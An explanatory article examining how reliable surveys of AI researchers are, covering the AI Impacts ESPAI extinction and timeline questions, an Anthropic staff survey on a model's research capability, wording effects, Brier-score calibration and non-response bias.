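# How reliable are surveys that ask AI researchers and developers about their own risks, capabilities and compute?

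## What do these surveys ask, and what makes an answer reliable?

People often survey AI researchers and developers to learn things that nobody can yet measure or that only insiders can know. These surveys ask when AI will match people at every kind of work, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, how much it already speeds up the development of new AI, and how much computing power it requires. Newspapers and companies quote the results, often as a number without the question that was asked.

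In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked 1,321 researchers what probability they put on future AI advances causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a median answer of 5%. The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher numbers.

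The other question comes from a survey that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran early in 2026. It asked sixteen of its technical staff whether Claude Opus 4.6, then about to launch, could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of work on the tools around it. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could do it already. Anthropic followed up with the five who had not answered "unlikely", and then reported that none of the sixteen believed the model met the description. According to *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the five never answered the question directly. Anthropic relied mainly on this survey when it decided that the model had not reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its safety policy requires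 stronger safeguards.

### Who answers, and about what

The extinction question comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts sends to people who have recently published at leading AI venues. Most of them have no part in building the largest models. A company's survey of its own staff can reach people who do, but they are answering their employer. Other studies recruit a panel. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts. In a Delphi study, panellists answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the others responded. Nearly all the experts had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and nine worked at a frontier AI company. Companies also answer questionnaires as organisations, and those answers may not reflect any one person's beliefs.

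Some survey questions are about future events, such as the arrival of a machine that can do any job. Others are about the abilities and dangers of the respondent's own systems, including their uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with AI tools than without them. The rest are about compute, the computing power that developers use to train, run and experiment with AI systems.

"Compute exposure" is not an established phrase in this literature. Here it means how much compute a developer uses, how much it expects to need, and how far its work would suffer without it. A developer can look up how much it used, but it has to forecast what it will need and guess how its work would have gone without that compute. ESPAI contains a question of this last kind, though about the whole field rather than any one developer. Respondents estimated how much less AI progress there would have been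 over the past decade if the cost of computing had fallen only about half as far, on a logarithmic scale. They thought this would have reduced progress more than halving any of four other inputs would have, among them funding and researcher effort. But so many people answered exactly 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspected some had misunderstood the question.

Polls of this sort date back to 1972, when Donald Michie polled British and American computer scientists. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled several groups of AI experts in 2012 and 2013, and the first ESPAI followed in 2016. Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up in 2019 but reworded many of the questions, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes. ESPAI ran again in 2022, 2023 and December 2024. The results of the last round appeared only in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's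 *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues published a large forecasting exercise that compared subject experts with superforecasters, people chosen for a strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments. Staff surveys are more recent. Anthropic listed an "internal model use survey" in the technical document it released with Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025.

### Four things "reliable" can mean

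Calling a survey "reliable" can refer to any of four properties, and an answer can have one without the others.

*Repeatability* means that the same person, asked again when nothing relevant has changed, gives much the same answer. Some ESPAI medians have held steady between rounds. The median for the extinction question was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines outperforming people at everything. But different samples of people answered each time, so these medians show that the profession's opinion was stable, while individuals' opinions may have changed a good deal. In the December 2024 round, the extinction median rose to 10%, which may simply mean that researchers had learned something. Anthropic's follow-up, one of the few cases in which the same people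 were asked twice, suggests poor repeatability. By the company's account, each of the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

*Coherence* means that questions whose answers must logically agree do get answers that agree. Anything that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043, so the probability for the later date cannot be lower. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (ESPAI, 2023), 196 people nevertheless gave lower probabilities for later dates, and the survey team excluded those answers as errors. Coherence can also fail between groups. The survey defines high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this an even chance by 2047, but other respondents, who were asked about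 every *occupation* instead of every task, put the even chance at 2116. It is debatable whether the two questions are equivalent, but if they are, at least one of those dates is a poor guide to when this will happen.

*Accuracy* means that the answer matches the fact. In an invented example, a team leader says in March that her project used 2,000 GPUs last year (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computation), and she gives the same answer in April. She is remembering the budget request, but the project actually used 3,100, as recorded in its logs. Her answer is repeatable but more than a third too low. It is also coherent, because if someone asks her for chip-hours, she will calculate them correctly from the same wrong number.

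*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 241 language models ESPAI's extinction question five times each, along with a question about the most likely cause. For 72% of the combinations of model and reasoning setting, all five runs named the same cause. That consistency is not evidence of what the cause would be.

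The fourth property is *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and frequencies, and it takes some arithmetic.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A single probability is almost never right or wrong. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance has not made a mistake if it doesn't happen. But an observer can collect many forecasts and check whether about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happened.

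Suppose that in January a researcher assigns probabilities to ten statements about the coming year, such as that a particular model will pass a certain test or that a company will release a certain system. She gives five of them 80% and the other five 20%. By December, four of the first five (80%) and one of the other five (20%) have come true. These rates match her probabilities, so on this record she is perfectly calibrated.

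The Brier score measures how accurate the forecasts are. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all the questions. A lower score is better.

| Stated probability | Outcome | Forecasts | Squared difference for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | happened | 4 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 80% | did not happen | 1 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 | 0.64 |
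| 20% | happened | 1 | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 20% | did not happen | 4 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 | 0.16 |

The total is 1.60, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.16. Now compare two colleagues who faced the same ten statements. One of them shrugged and put 50% on everything. Five of the ten came true, so he is perfectly calibrated too, but he has told nobody anything, and his score is 0.25. The other shared the researcher's hunches and had no doubts about them, so she said 100% where the researcher said 80%, and 0% where the researcher said 20%. She was right eight times and wrong twice, at a cost of a full point each time, and scores 0.20. Her hunches were as good as the researcher's and her confidence made the forecasts worse. (The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the probability she believes.)

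Ten forecasts are far too few to establish any of this about a real person. If someone's 80% judgements are perfectly calibrated, exactly four out of five will come true only 41% of the time, and all five will come true about a third of the time. A serious test needs at least dozens of resolved questions. Survey respondents usually answer a few questions, once, about events years away, so nobody knows how well calibrated most of them are. Grace and colleagues say that, as far as they know, their respondents have no unusual skill at forecasting. After its earlier experiments on productivity, METR is sceptical that developers are calibrated about how AI affects their own work.

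### When a median beats the people behind it

A survey's overall figure can still be more accurate than nearly all of the individual answers. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 100 and five people guess 40, 70, 105, 150 and 300. On average they miss by 69, but the median, 105, misses by only 5 because the low and high guesses offset one another. Extreme guesses also have little effect on the median, which would still be 105 if the last person had guessed 3,000.

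The offsetting depends on the errors being each person's own. One can write any answer as

answer = truth + shared error + own error

and then see what happens as the group grows. In an average of *n* answers, the typical size of what remains of the own errors shrinks with the square root of *n*. If forecasters' own errors about a date are typically 20 years, then 1,600 forecasters bring this down to 20/√1600, or half a year, and the median behaves in much the same way. The shared error does not shrink at all. Suppose the five people above had all read the same exaggerated article and doubled their guesses. The median would be 210, and ten thousand more readers of that article would not have helped.

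AI researchers can easily share errors because they read the same papers, watch the same benchmarks (standard tests developers use to compare models) and follow the same news. Some also work for the same company, and everyone who receives a given question sees the same wording. Grace and colleagues are therefore ambivalent about their own combined results. They note that averages of many noisy predictions have been fairly accurate in other fields, but also that small changes in a question changed the answers a lot, which suggests that even the combined answer to any one version is not an accurate guide. A large sample does not solve this problem, because it only gives a more precise estimate of how researchers answer that particular wording.

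### Which answers anyone can check

How much of this matters in a given case depends on whether the correct answer will ever be known. Some answers can be checked quickly, such as a forecast of next year's score on a benchmark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), twelve of the coauthors estimated, before the experiment began, the chance that an AI agent would write a paper good enough to get a favourable review from the researchers who had first worked on the question. Two said 10% or less, nine gave figures between 20% and 60%, and one said 95%. Each forecast can be scored once the reviews are in. If the review is unfavourable, a forecast of 95% gets a Brier score of 0.90 and a forecast of 10% gets 0.01, where lower is better. If it is favourable, the scores are 0.0025 and 0.81.

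Other questions have answers that somebody could look up or measure, though hardly anyone does. The number of GPUs a project used is in the developer's logs, which outsiders cannot see. Uplift, the difference a tool makes to people's work, is harder to check but can be measured with an experiment that compares people working with and without the tool. Without such checks, readers have little basis for judging an answer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites Anthropic researchers' own estimate that a model called Claude Mythos Preview had made them roughly four times as productive, and adds that there are reasons to think the figure is too high.

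Other answers are forecasts, which can only be checked later. In August 2025 a group of experts and superforecasters put the chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029 at between 8% and 20%. That forecast can be checked fairly soon. Portfolio reports that researchers in the latest ESPAI round gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by 2042. Decisions influenced by that forecast will have been made long before anyone can check it.

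The extinction question is harder to score than any of these. Its main version has no end date, so it can never be settled as "no", and if extinction did happen, nobody would be left to score the answers. Adding a deadline would not solve this. If a century passed safely, a person who said 5% would get a Brier score of 0.0025 and a person who said 0.1% would get 0.000001. Both scores are excellent, and one uneventful century cannot show which person judged the risk better.

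One way to judge long-range forecasts is to test the same people on short-range questions and trust their long-range answers if they do well. This has some support, but a poor short-range record is better evidence against someone's long-range forecasts than a good record is in their favor. Someone who is wildly overconfident about next year's benchmarks has probably not been careful about 2060. Predicting those benchmarks well shows only that a person can follow a trend they see every week, and nobody has had the chance to follow a trend in the loss of human control over machines.

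Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds of ESPAI, asks readers of AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods to treat the forecasts as "rough estimates". She argues for collecting them partly because people used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey shows that this is false. Her argument holds even if the 5% forecast is badly wrong, as long as the survey accurately reports what researchers believe. We can already investigate whether it does, starting with how the questions were worded.

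## How much does the wording of a question change the answer?

AI Impacts randomly divides its respondents into groups and gives each group a different version of a question. Apart from chance differences, only the wording varies between groups, so if their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible.

Comparing surveys can't show how much the wording matters unless people were randomly assigned to the different versions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used ESPAI's extinction question with an audience at Harvard University, but added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank to fill in. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, against 5% among AI researchers in 2023. The effect of the wording can't be separated from the effects of asking different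 people, who had chosen to attend, and of more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

ESPAI's random splits avoid that problem. In 2023, half the respondents got "fixed-years" questions about timing and half got "fixed-probabilities" questions, and each person kept one format throughout. A separate split sent 1,714 people to a question about machines doing every task and 774 to one about machines doing every occupation. A third split divided respondents among three versions of the extinction question.

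Some changes of wording make no clear difference. One question gives examples of AI safety research, then asks how much society should prioritise such research. In 2023, about half of the 1,329 people who answered it saw an extra example, on reducing bias in AI models. Grace and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' answers. Wording had a much larger effect on answers to the questions about dates.

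### Asking for a year or for a probability

In a fixed-years question, respondents estimate how likely an event is within 10, 20 or 40 years. In a fixed-probabilities question, they estimate how many years it will take for the probability of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Someone with a settled view of the future should give consistent answers in both formats.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, forecasts of when machines could do every task, or high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), depended on how the question was asked. Half the sample was asked when the chance of HLMI would reach 50%, and the median answer was 20 years. The other half was asked how likely HLMI was after a set number of years, and the median answer was 30% for 20 years and reached 50% only for 40 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports these raw answers. After fitting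 curves to the answers, Grace and colleagues put the 50% point 17 years away in one format and 34 in the other. Either format alone would have given a headline date of about 2040 or about 2057, and combining them gave the published date of 2047.

The effect of question format is one of the best-replicated findings about these surveys. It appeared in ESPAI in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect in a separate 2019 survey, where the fixed-probabilities format produced timelines 57% shorter. In a statistical model that included respondents' backgrounds and features of the survey, only the format significantly predicted the length of a respondent's timeline.

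One possible explanation is that people take the numbers in a question as hints. If a question mentions 40 years, they may assume that 40 years is a sensible period to think about, whereas if they have to fill in a blank, they may choose something shorter. This is a guess, and even if it were right, it wouldn't show which format is more accurate. Grace and colleagues don't know either, so they give both formats equal weight. This is reasonable, but it means that the 2047 date depends partly on a decision to split the sample in half.

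### From three answers to one curve

To combine the formats, the analysts have to put everyone's answers in the same form. Each respondent entered three numbers, and each number gives one point, a probability *p* by a time *t*. The analysts use the three points to build a curve, *F*(*t*), that gives the respondent's probability for every year.

They take the curve from the gamma family, whose members start at zero and climb towards 100%. Two adjustable numbers, *k* and *θ*, set its shape and how far it stretches over time:

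*F*(*t*) = 1/(Γ(*k*)*θ*^*k*) × ∫₀^*t* *x*^(*k*−1) e^(−*x*/*θ*) d*x*

The factor in front only makes sure that the curve ends at 100%. For each respondent, a computer looks for the *k* and *θ* that make this sum as small as possible:

[*p*₁ − *F*(*t*₁)]² + [*p*₂ − *F*(*t*₂)]² + [*p*₃ − *F*(*t*₃)]²

Once each respondent has a fitted curve, the analysts average the heights of all the curves at each year to form a new curve. The headline date, 2047, is the year in which this average curve crosses 50%, rather than an answer that the typical respondent gave.

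There are several things to dislike about this. A curve with two adjustable numbers can always pass through two points but usually not through three. Adamczewski found a respondent who had given a 90% chance within 150 years and whose fitted curve said 99.98%. By his informal estimate, more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. A gamma curve also has to approach 100% eventually, although some respondents think the event may never happen. (When people typed "never", AI Impacts entered 100 million years.)

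These faults hardly affect the group result. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points, and the overall curve barely changed. He also tried other families of curves and another way of measuring the errors, with little effect.

The choice between averaging the curves and taking their median did matter. Suppose seven of ten people give an event a 2% chance of happening by 2040 and the other three give it 90%. The mean is 28.4% and the median is 2%. Both are correct summaries, but the mean makes the event sound like a serious possibility and the median makes it sound remote. ESPAI's answers about occupations are similar. For 2040 and 2060, most people's curves give very low probabilities and a minority's give high ones. For 2080 and 2100, there is one cluster near zero and another near certainty, and an average that falls between them matches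 almost nobody's view.

In every case Adamczewski plotted, the median curve starts below the mean curve and later rises above it. The median therefore gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones, which makes the group look more confident. The choice between mean and median often affects the 50% date less. Zhang and colleagues found that the two methods gave remarkably close 50% dates for their 2019 data. They also reanalysed the 2016 ESPAI answers with their median method and got a 50% date for HLMI of 2058, compared with 2061 under Grace and colleagues' averaging.

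Adamczewski chose the median, but he rates his confidence that this is an improvement as "very low". He also considered averaging the odds geometrically, but couldn't because many respondents answered 0%, and a single 0% can make the result zero regardless of the other answers. The geometric method gives extreme answers more influence, which would be attractive if people who say 0.1% really mean it. If one forecaster says 10% and another changes her answer from 1% to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric version falls from about 3.2% to 1.0%.

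### Every task and every occupation

The largest gap within ESPAI is between forecasts for HLMI and forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The gap has appeared in three successive rounds.

| Round | Even chance of HLMI | Even chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
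| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

As AI Impacts defines the two, FAOL should not come much later than HLMI. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, operates on them, decides when to stop and explains to the family what happened. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of these, and no part of the job requires a human. The same is true of every other occupation.

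If anything, FAOL should come first, because HLMI also includes the many tasks people do that belong to no occupation. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, calls HLMI "a very high bar" and points out that it covers all tasks, not only intellectual ones. Both definitions concern what is feasible, regardless of whether anyone would adopt it, so slow adoption by employers can't explain the difference either.

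Each respondent saw only one of the two questions, so none contradicted themselves. But the groups were assigned at random, so the HLMI group would presumably also have given much later dates if it had been asked the FAOL question. Is there a way to read the two questions that would make both sets of dates consistent?

Grace and colleagues offer several explanations for the later FAOL dates. One is that only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major negative disruption, so respondents who expect a war or a collapse could consistently give a later date for FAOL. According to Adamczewski's figures, the FAOL curve reaches 20% in 2051, when the HLMI curve is a little above 50%. If the two are really the same event and disruption explains the whole difference, there would have to be roughly a 60% chance that something prevents it by 2051, since 40% of 50% is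 20%. A few respondents may expect that much disruption within 28 years, but it is hard to believe that the group as a whole does.

The questions asked just before the FAOL question are a more promising explanation. Respondents first said when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and the most common category was computer and mathematical jobs, their own field. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and thinks of typical tasks. If so, the later date might be the more considered one.

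Other respondents may have misinterpreted AI Impacts' questions. Grace and colleagues tested the questions on people beforehand and suspect that some think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. Some respondents may also have considered adoption despite the instruction to ignore it. If so, their answers would be consistent, but 2116 would partly be a forecast of when employers will use the machines, and 2047 would be the better guide to when the machines will be possible.

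Another result slightly favours the earlier date. AI Impacts asked people how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it. If progress continued at the same pace, the median answer implies reaching human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. However, HLMI requires machines to reach human level in *every* area, so it can't arrive before the slowest area gets there, and progress in a typical area is little evidence of when that will be.

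Adamczewski proposes treating HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and pooling the answers with equal weight. With his median method, this gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. His practical reason is that people quote whichever date suits them. Of 20 articles he checked that cite the 2023 survey, seven reported at least one of the two results. Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

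Selective quotation is a real problem, but pooling the HLMI and FAOL answers seems the wrong way to fix it. Adamczewski argues that it would be inconsistent to object, because the original analysis already pools the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. But those two formats are clearly about the same event, and it is unclear whether HLMI and FAOL are. If the FAOL respondents were thinking about adoption, the pooled date of 2073 doesn't correspond to any single event. Printing the HLMI and FAOL dates side by side would deal with selective quotation just as well, at least for readers who see the original.

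His other recommendation, to show how far respondents disagree, is easier to accept. The narrow band around ESPAI's published curve shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. In the pooled data, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048. He concedes in a footnote that some of this spread may not be disagreement, since a purist could say that people whose answers depend so heavily on the wording have no stable opinion.

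The gap also affects how to read the latest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2042 date that Portfolio reported from it is an HLMI date, five years earlier than the HLMI date from 2023. Determining whether the gap between tasks and occupations has closed also requires the FAOL date from the same round.

### Asking the same question again

If a question's wording pushes answers in the same direction every time, changes between survey rounds may be informative even when the predicted dates themselves are not, just as bathroom scales that always read three kilos too high can still show that someone has lost weight. This is partly why AI Impacts has kept almost all of its questions the same since 2016.

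The changes between 2022 and 2023 hold up well by this standard. The forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, and the date for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. Even the fixed-years respondents, who give later dates, in 2023 put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 figure. Forecasts moved earlier under every version of the question, so researchers probably did come to expect both sooner.

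Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved 28 years later. Someone who followed only the HLMI question would have concluded that expert opinion was steady, rather than that experts had dramatically lost confidence in AI, as the FAOL question suggested. A trend that appears under only one of two similar wordings is weak evidence that expert opinion has changed.

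These comparisons also involve different groups of people. To find out whether individuals change their minds, Zhang and colleagues contacted all 352 respondents from 2016 again. Of the 84 who replied, 49 could be matched with their earlier answers and had received the same question format both times. Their combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076.

A shift of fourteen years is large, but with only 49 people it is not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that researchers became more cautious. A sample this small could also easily miss a real change, so the result doesn't establish that their views were stable either.

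Respondents to the same survey may have paid little attention to definitions. Zhang and colleagues gave people who had not taken part in 2016 an easier milestone, in which machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. This should happen sooner than machines doing *every* task. Yet the new respondents gave it an even chance by 2060, while respondents in 2016 had given 2058 for the harder milestone. Researchers may have become more pessimistic about progress in those three years and so cancelled out the effect of the easier definition, or they may have read both definitions as "human-level AI". The data can't show which explanation is right, because respondents weren't randomly assigned to the two definitions.

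### Three versions of the extinction question

At first glance, answers about extinction seem to change less with the wording than answers about dates do. In 2023, AI Impacts used three versions of the extinction question, which differed in the cause given and in whether there was a deadline.

| What causes it | Respondents | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
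| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The second median is twice the first, although the share of people who answered 10% or more (last column) differs by only about four percentage points. Such a small difference can double the median because people like round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or exactly 10%. If 47% of a group answer 10% or more, the median is 5%, and if 51% do, it is 10%.

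The same caution applies to the rise from 5% to 10% in the December 2024 round, which could have come from a small shift in opinion or from comparing the first version of the question in one year with the second version in another.

Still, the difference between the first two versions is probably real, and it is illogical. The second version covers only extinction caused by losing control of AI, while the first also includes other causes, such as people deliberately using AI to build weapons. The probability of the second therefore can't be higher. But its mean is higher by 3.2 percentage points, a difference that chance alone would produce less than once in a hundred tries. The 2022 survey had the same pattern in smaller groups, with means of 15.7% and 20.5%. Psychologists call this kind of mistake the conjunction fallacy. A specific story can seem more likely than the general category it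 belongs to because it is easier to imagine.

The third version asks only about the next century, which should lower the answer. The median stayed at 5% and the mean was 1.8 points lower, a difference small enough to be chance. Either researchers reasonably think that nearly all of the danger falls within that period, or they reported a general level of worry regardless of the time limit.

AI Impacts also asked almost all respondents a fourth question, which told them to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The last category includes disasters short of extinction, and respondents no longer had to allow for the chance that HLMI never arrives. Both differences should raise the answer. The median was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, a little over half the mean for the first version.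 Having to assign percentages to four other outcomes may have lowered the figure for the worst one, especially among people who would otherwise have written 50% or more.

Katja Grace concludes that the median estimate of at least a 5% chance of something like extinction is robust across these questions. That is right for the medians, but the means are less robust, and news reports that quote a mean of 16% should say which question it comes from. Grace also acknowledges that it isn't clear how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents described other disasters in their comments, and a report of "a 5% chance of human extinction" leaves out the half of the question about permanent disempowerment.

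### When the question asks for "1 in X"

All of these versions ask for a percentage. In a forecasting exercise published in 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues first showed people the odds of some rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. They then asked for the probability of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than when they had asked in the ordinary way.

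Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, the difference between 1 in 20 and 1 in 20 million. No other wording effect in this literature is nearly as large. If it carried over to ESPAI, the 5% median would be better evidence about the percentage format than about AI.

The result may not carry over to AI researchers, because the people in the experiment were members of the public with college degrees. Grace and colleagues suggest that training in AI and quantitative work could make researchers harder to sway. That is plausible, but wording still affects researchers, whose answers differed twofold between fixed-years and fixed-probabilities questions. The experiment also changed two things at once, so the low answers could have come from the lightning example, the "1 in X" format or both.

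In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace replies to the objection that people who answer 5% may really mean a tiny number. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% but felt obliged to enter a whole number would type 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see how they would get to 5%. It is also hard to explain the many answers of 10% or 50% this way. Grace adds that, to her knowledge, the effect has been seen only once. Even if it proved to be common, it would still be unclear whether the lower answers were more reliable.

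The first of these arguments, Grace's about rounding, counts against the idea that respondents have a tiny number in mind and round it badly. It doesn't address the possibility that most people have no number in mind at all. They may have only a feeling, something like "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and look for a number that expresses it on the scale in front of them. On a scale from 0% to 100%, they might choose 5%, and after reading about lightning, they might choose one in a few million. If so, people who said 10% or 50% are simply more worried, and their answers would shift with the wording too.

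Her last point is stronger. If thinking about rare events made people permanently lower their estimates, those who have thought most about advanced AI should give the lowest estimates, since they have had the most time to come across such comparisons. But ESPAI respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. However, people who were never worried have less reason to spend time on the subject, so this group may include many people who started with high estimates and kept them.

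Grace is right that we have no special reason to believe the lower answers. We can count lightning deaths, but no such count exists for AI, and an example that mentions "1 in 300,000" nudges people as much as a scale marked in percent does. The answers from the two formats span an enormous range, and we can't tell from either format where in that range the truth lies.

The 5% median is good evidence that many researchers take the possibility of extinction seriously, but much weaker evidence that they think it is 5% likely rather than, say, 0.5%. AI Impacts already splits its respondents at random, so it could test how much the wording matters by showing one group the lightning example and asking them to answer in the form "1 in X".

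## Who answers, and how much could the missing answers matter?

In October 2023, AI Impacts wrote to 20,066 people who had published at six leading AI venues the year before. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. AI Impacts counted anyone who answered at least one question as having replied.

The missing 85% skew the results only if they would have answered differently, an error statisticians call non-response bias. A researcher who skips the survey because she has a paper due that week doesn't cause this bias, since deadlines have little to do with opinions about AI. But when researchers ignore the email because they find talk of AI risk silly, the people who remain are more worried than the profession as a whole.

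### The worst case

Suppose that half of the respondents put the risk at 5% or more. The share of *all* invited authors who would do so is then

share = 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.85 × *q*

where *q* is the share among people who didn't reply. Nobody knows *q*. If it is zero, the total is 7.5%, and if it is one, the total is 92.5%.

The response rate alone therefore doesn't show whether the survey's results are reliable. A commenter called lilly, responding to AI Impacts' summary of the survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that leading medical journals expect response rates above 60%. A 60% rate would be better, but the same arithmetic would still leave a range from 30% to 70%. If the 15% who replied were as representative as a random sample of the list, 2,778 people would be far more than enough for a reliable estimate.

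The ends of the range are also very unlikely. The true share would be 7.5% only if every author who puts the risk at 5% or more had replied. A more useful test is how much reply rates would have to differ to change the conclusion. Respondents couldn't skip the question about how good or bad HLMI would be for humanity, and 57.8% of them gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The table shows how many of all invited authors would be in this group, labelled "worried", if its members were more likely to reply than everyone else.

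| Worried people likelier to reply by a factor of | Their reply rate | Everyone else's reply rate | Worried share of all invited authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 58% |
| 1.4 | 17.5% | 12.5% | 49% |
| 2 | 21% | 11% | 41% |
| 3 | 28% | 9% | 31% |
| 10 | 72% | 7% | 12% |

A factor of ten is hard to believe, because 72% of any group of busy researchers don't answer an unsolicited email. Another commenter on the forum found even a factor of three implausibly large for a survey about "progress in AI" and expected something nearer 1.5. But a factor of only 1.4 would push the median below 5%. The median is therefore less robust than the claim that a large minority of AI researchers are worried, which still holds at a factor of three.

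### The critics' case

lilly's objection was that many AI researchers don't seem concerned about risk, may not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently if they had. The people who did reply were probably younger, more often academics and more likely to know AI Impacts' earlier surveys. A computer science professor had also told lilly that the results didn't match the level of concern among friends and colleagues. Katja Grace asked in reply why anyone should consider that kind of impression a less biased source. It is a fair question, since a professor's friends are a sample too, and not a random one.

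Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), gave the critics a concrete example of a senior researcher who stayed out of the sample because of his opinions. He declined his invitation after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complains that many of the questions take the "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective".

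How many others did the same? People could drop out at several points, and AI Impacts has some evidence about each.

Most non-respondents never went further than the invitation email, which described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. However, it named some of the organisers and linked to earlier rounds, which had received a lot of press coverage. In 2022 Katja Grace tried different combinations of logos on the invitation, including the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is well known for its warnings about AI. Each combination drew replies from 8–9% of people before any reminders. She says in AI Impacts' FAQ that this wasn't a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the email at the same time.

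AI Impacts also offered respondents $50, or an equivalent donation to charity, for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. It first tested the offer on a random 5% of the list and sent the survey without it to another 5%. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone. Payment is a good remedy for this bias because it gives people who don't care about the subject a reason to answer. It works less well on people with high salaries, and larger payments may not help. Grace told lilly that an offer of $100 the year before had, "if anything", lowered the response rate, which lilly found hard to believe.

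Dietterich left at the next point, after looking at the questions. According to Grace, only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages before the software required an answer, and only the third mentioned extinction. Suppose all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%. Adding them to the sample would lower the share who put it at 5% or more from 58% to 49%. That is the largest effect their leaving could have had, and the real effect must be smaller, since some surely left because they were bored or interrupted.

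About 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the end of the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. The most skipped question was about when machines could replace AI researchers, and 90% still answered it. These figures contradict the popular criticism that unconcerned researchers gave up in disgust halfway through.

People who work on AI safety probably replied more often than others, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had received invitations. This could have inflated the share of respondents who were worried. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If all of them were in the worried group and AI Impacts excluded their answers, the worried share would fall from 58% to 53%.

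Grace's best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the subject. Their median answer to the extinction questions was still 5%, compared with 9% for those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal". (In one of the paper's tables, 71% of this second group gave more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. That can't be right if the group's median on the same question was 5%, as it is in another table.) People who have thought little about a subject are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey to campaign about it, so campaigners aren't responsible for the 5%.

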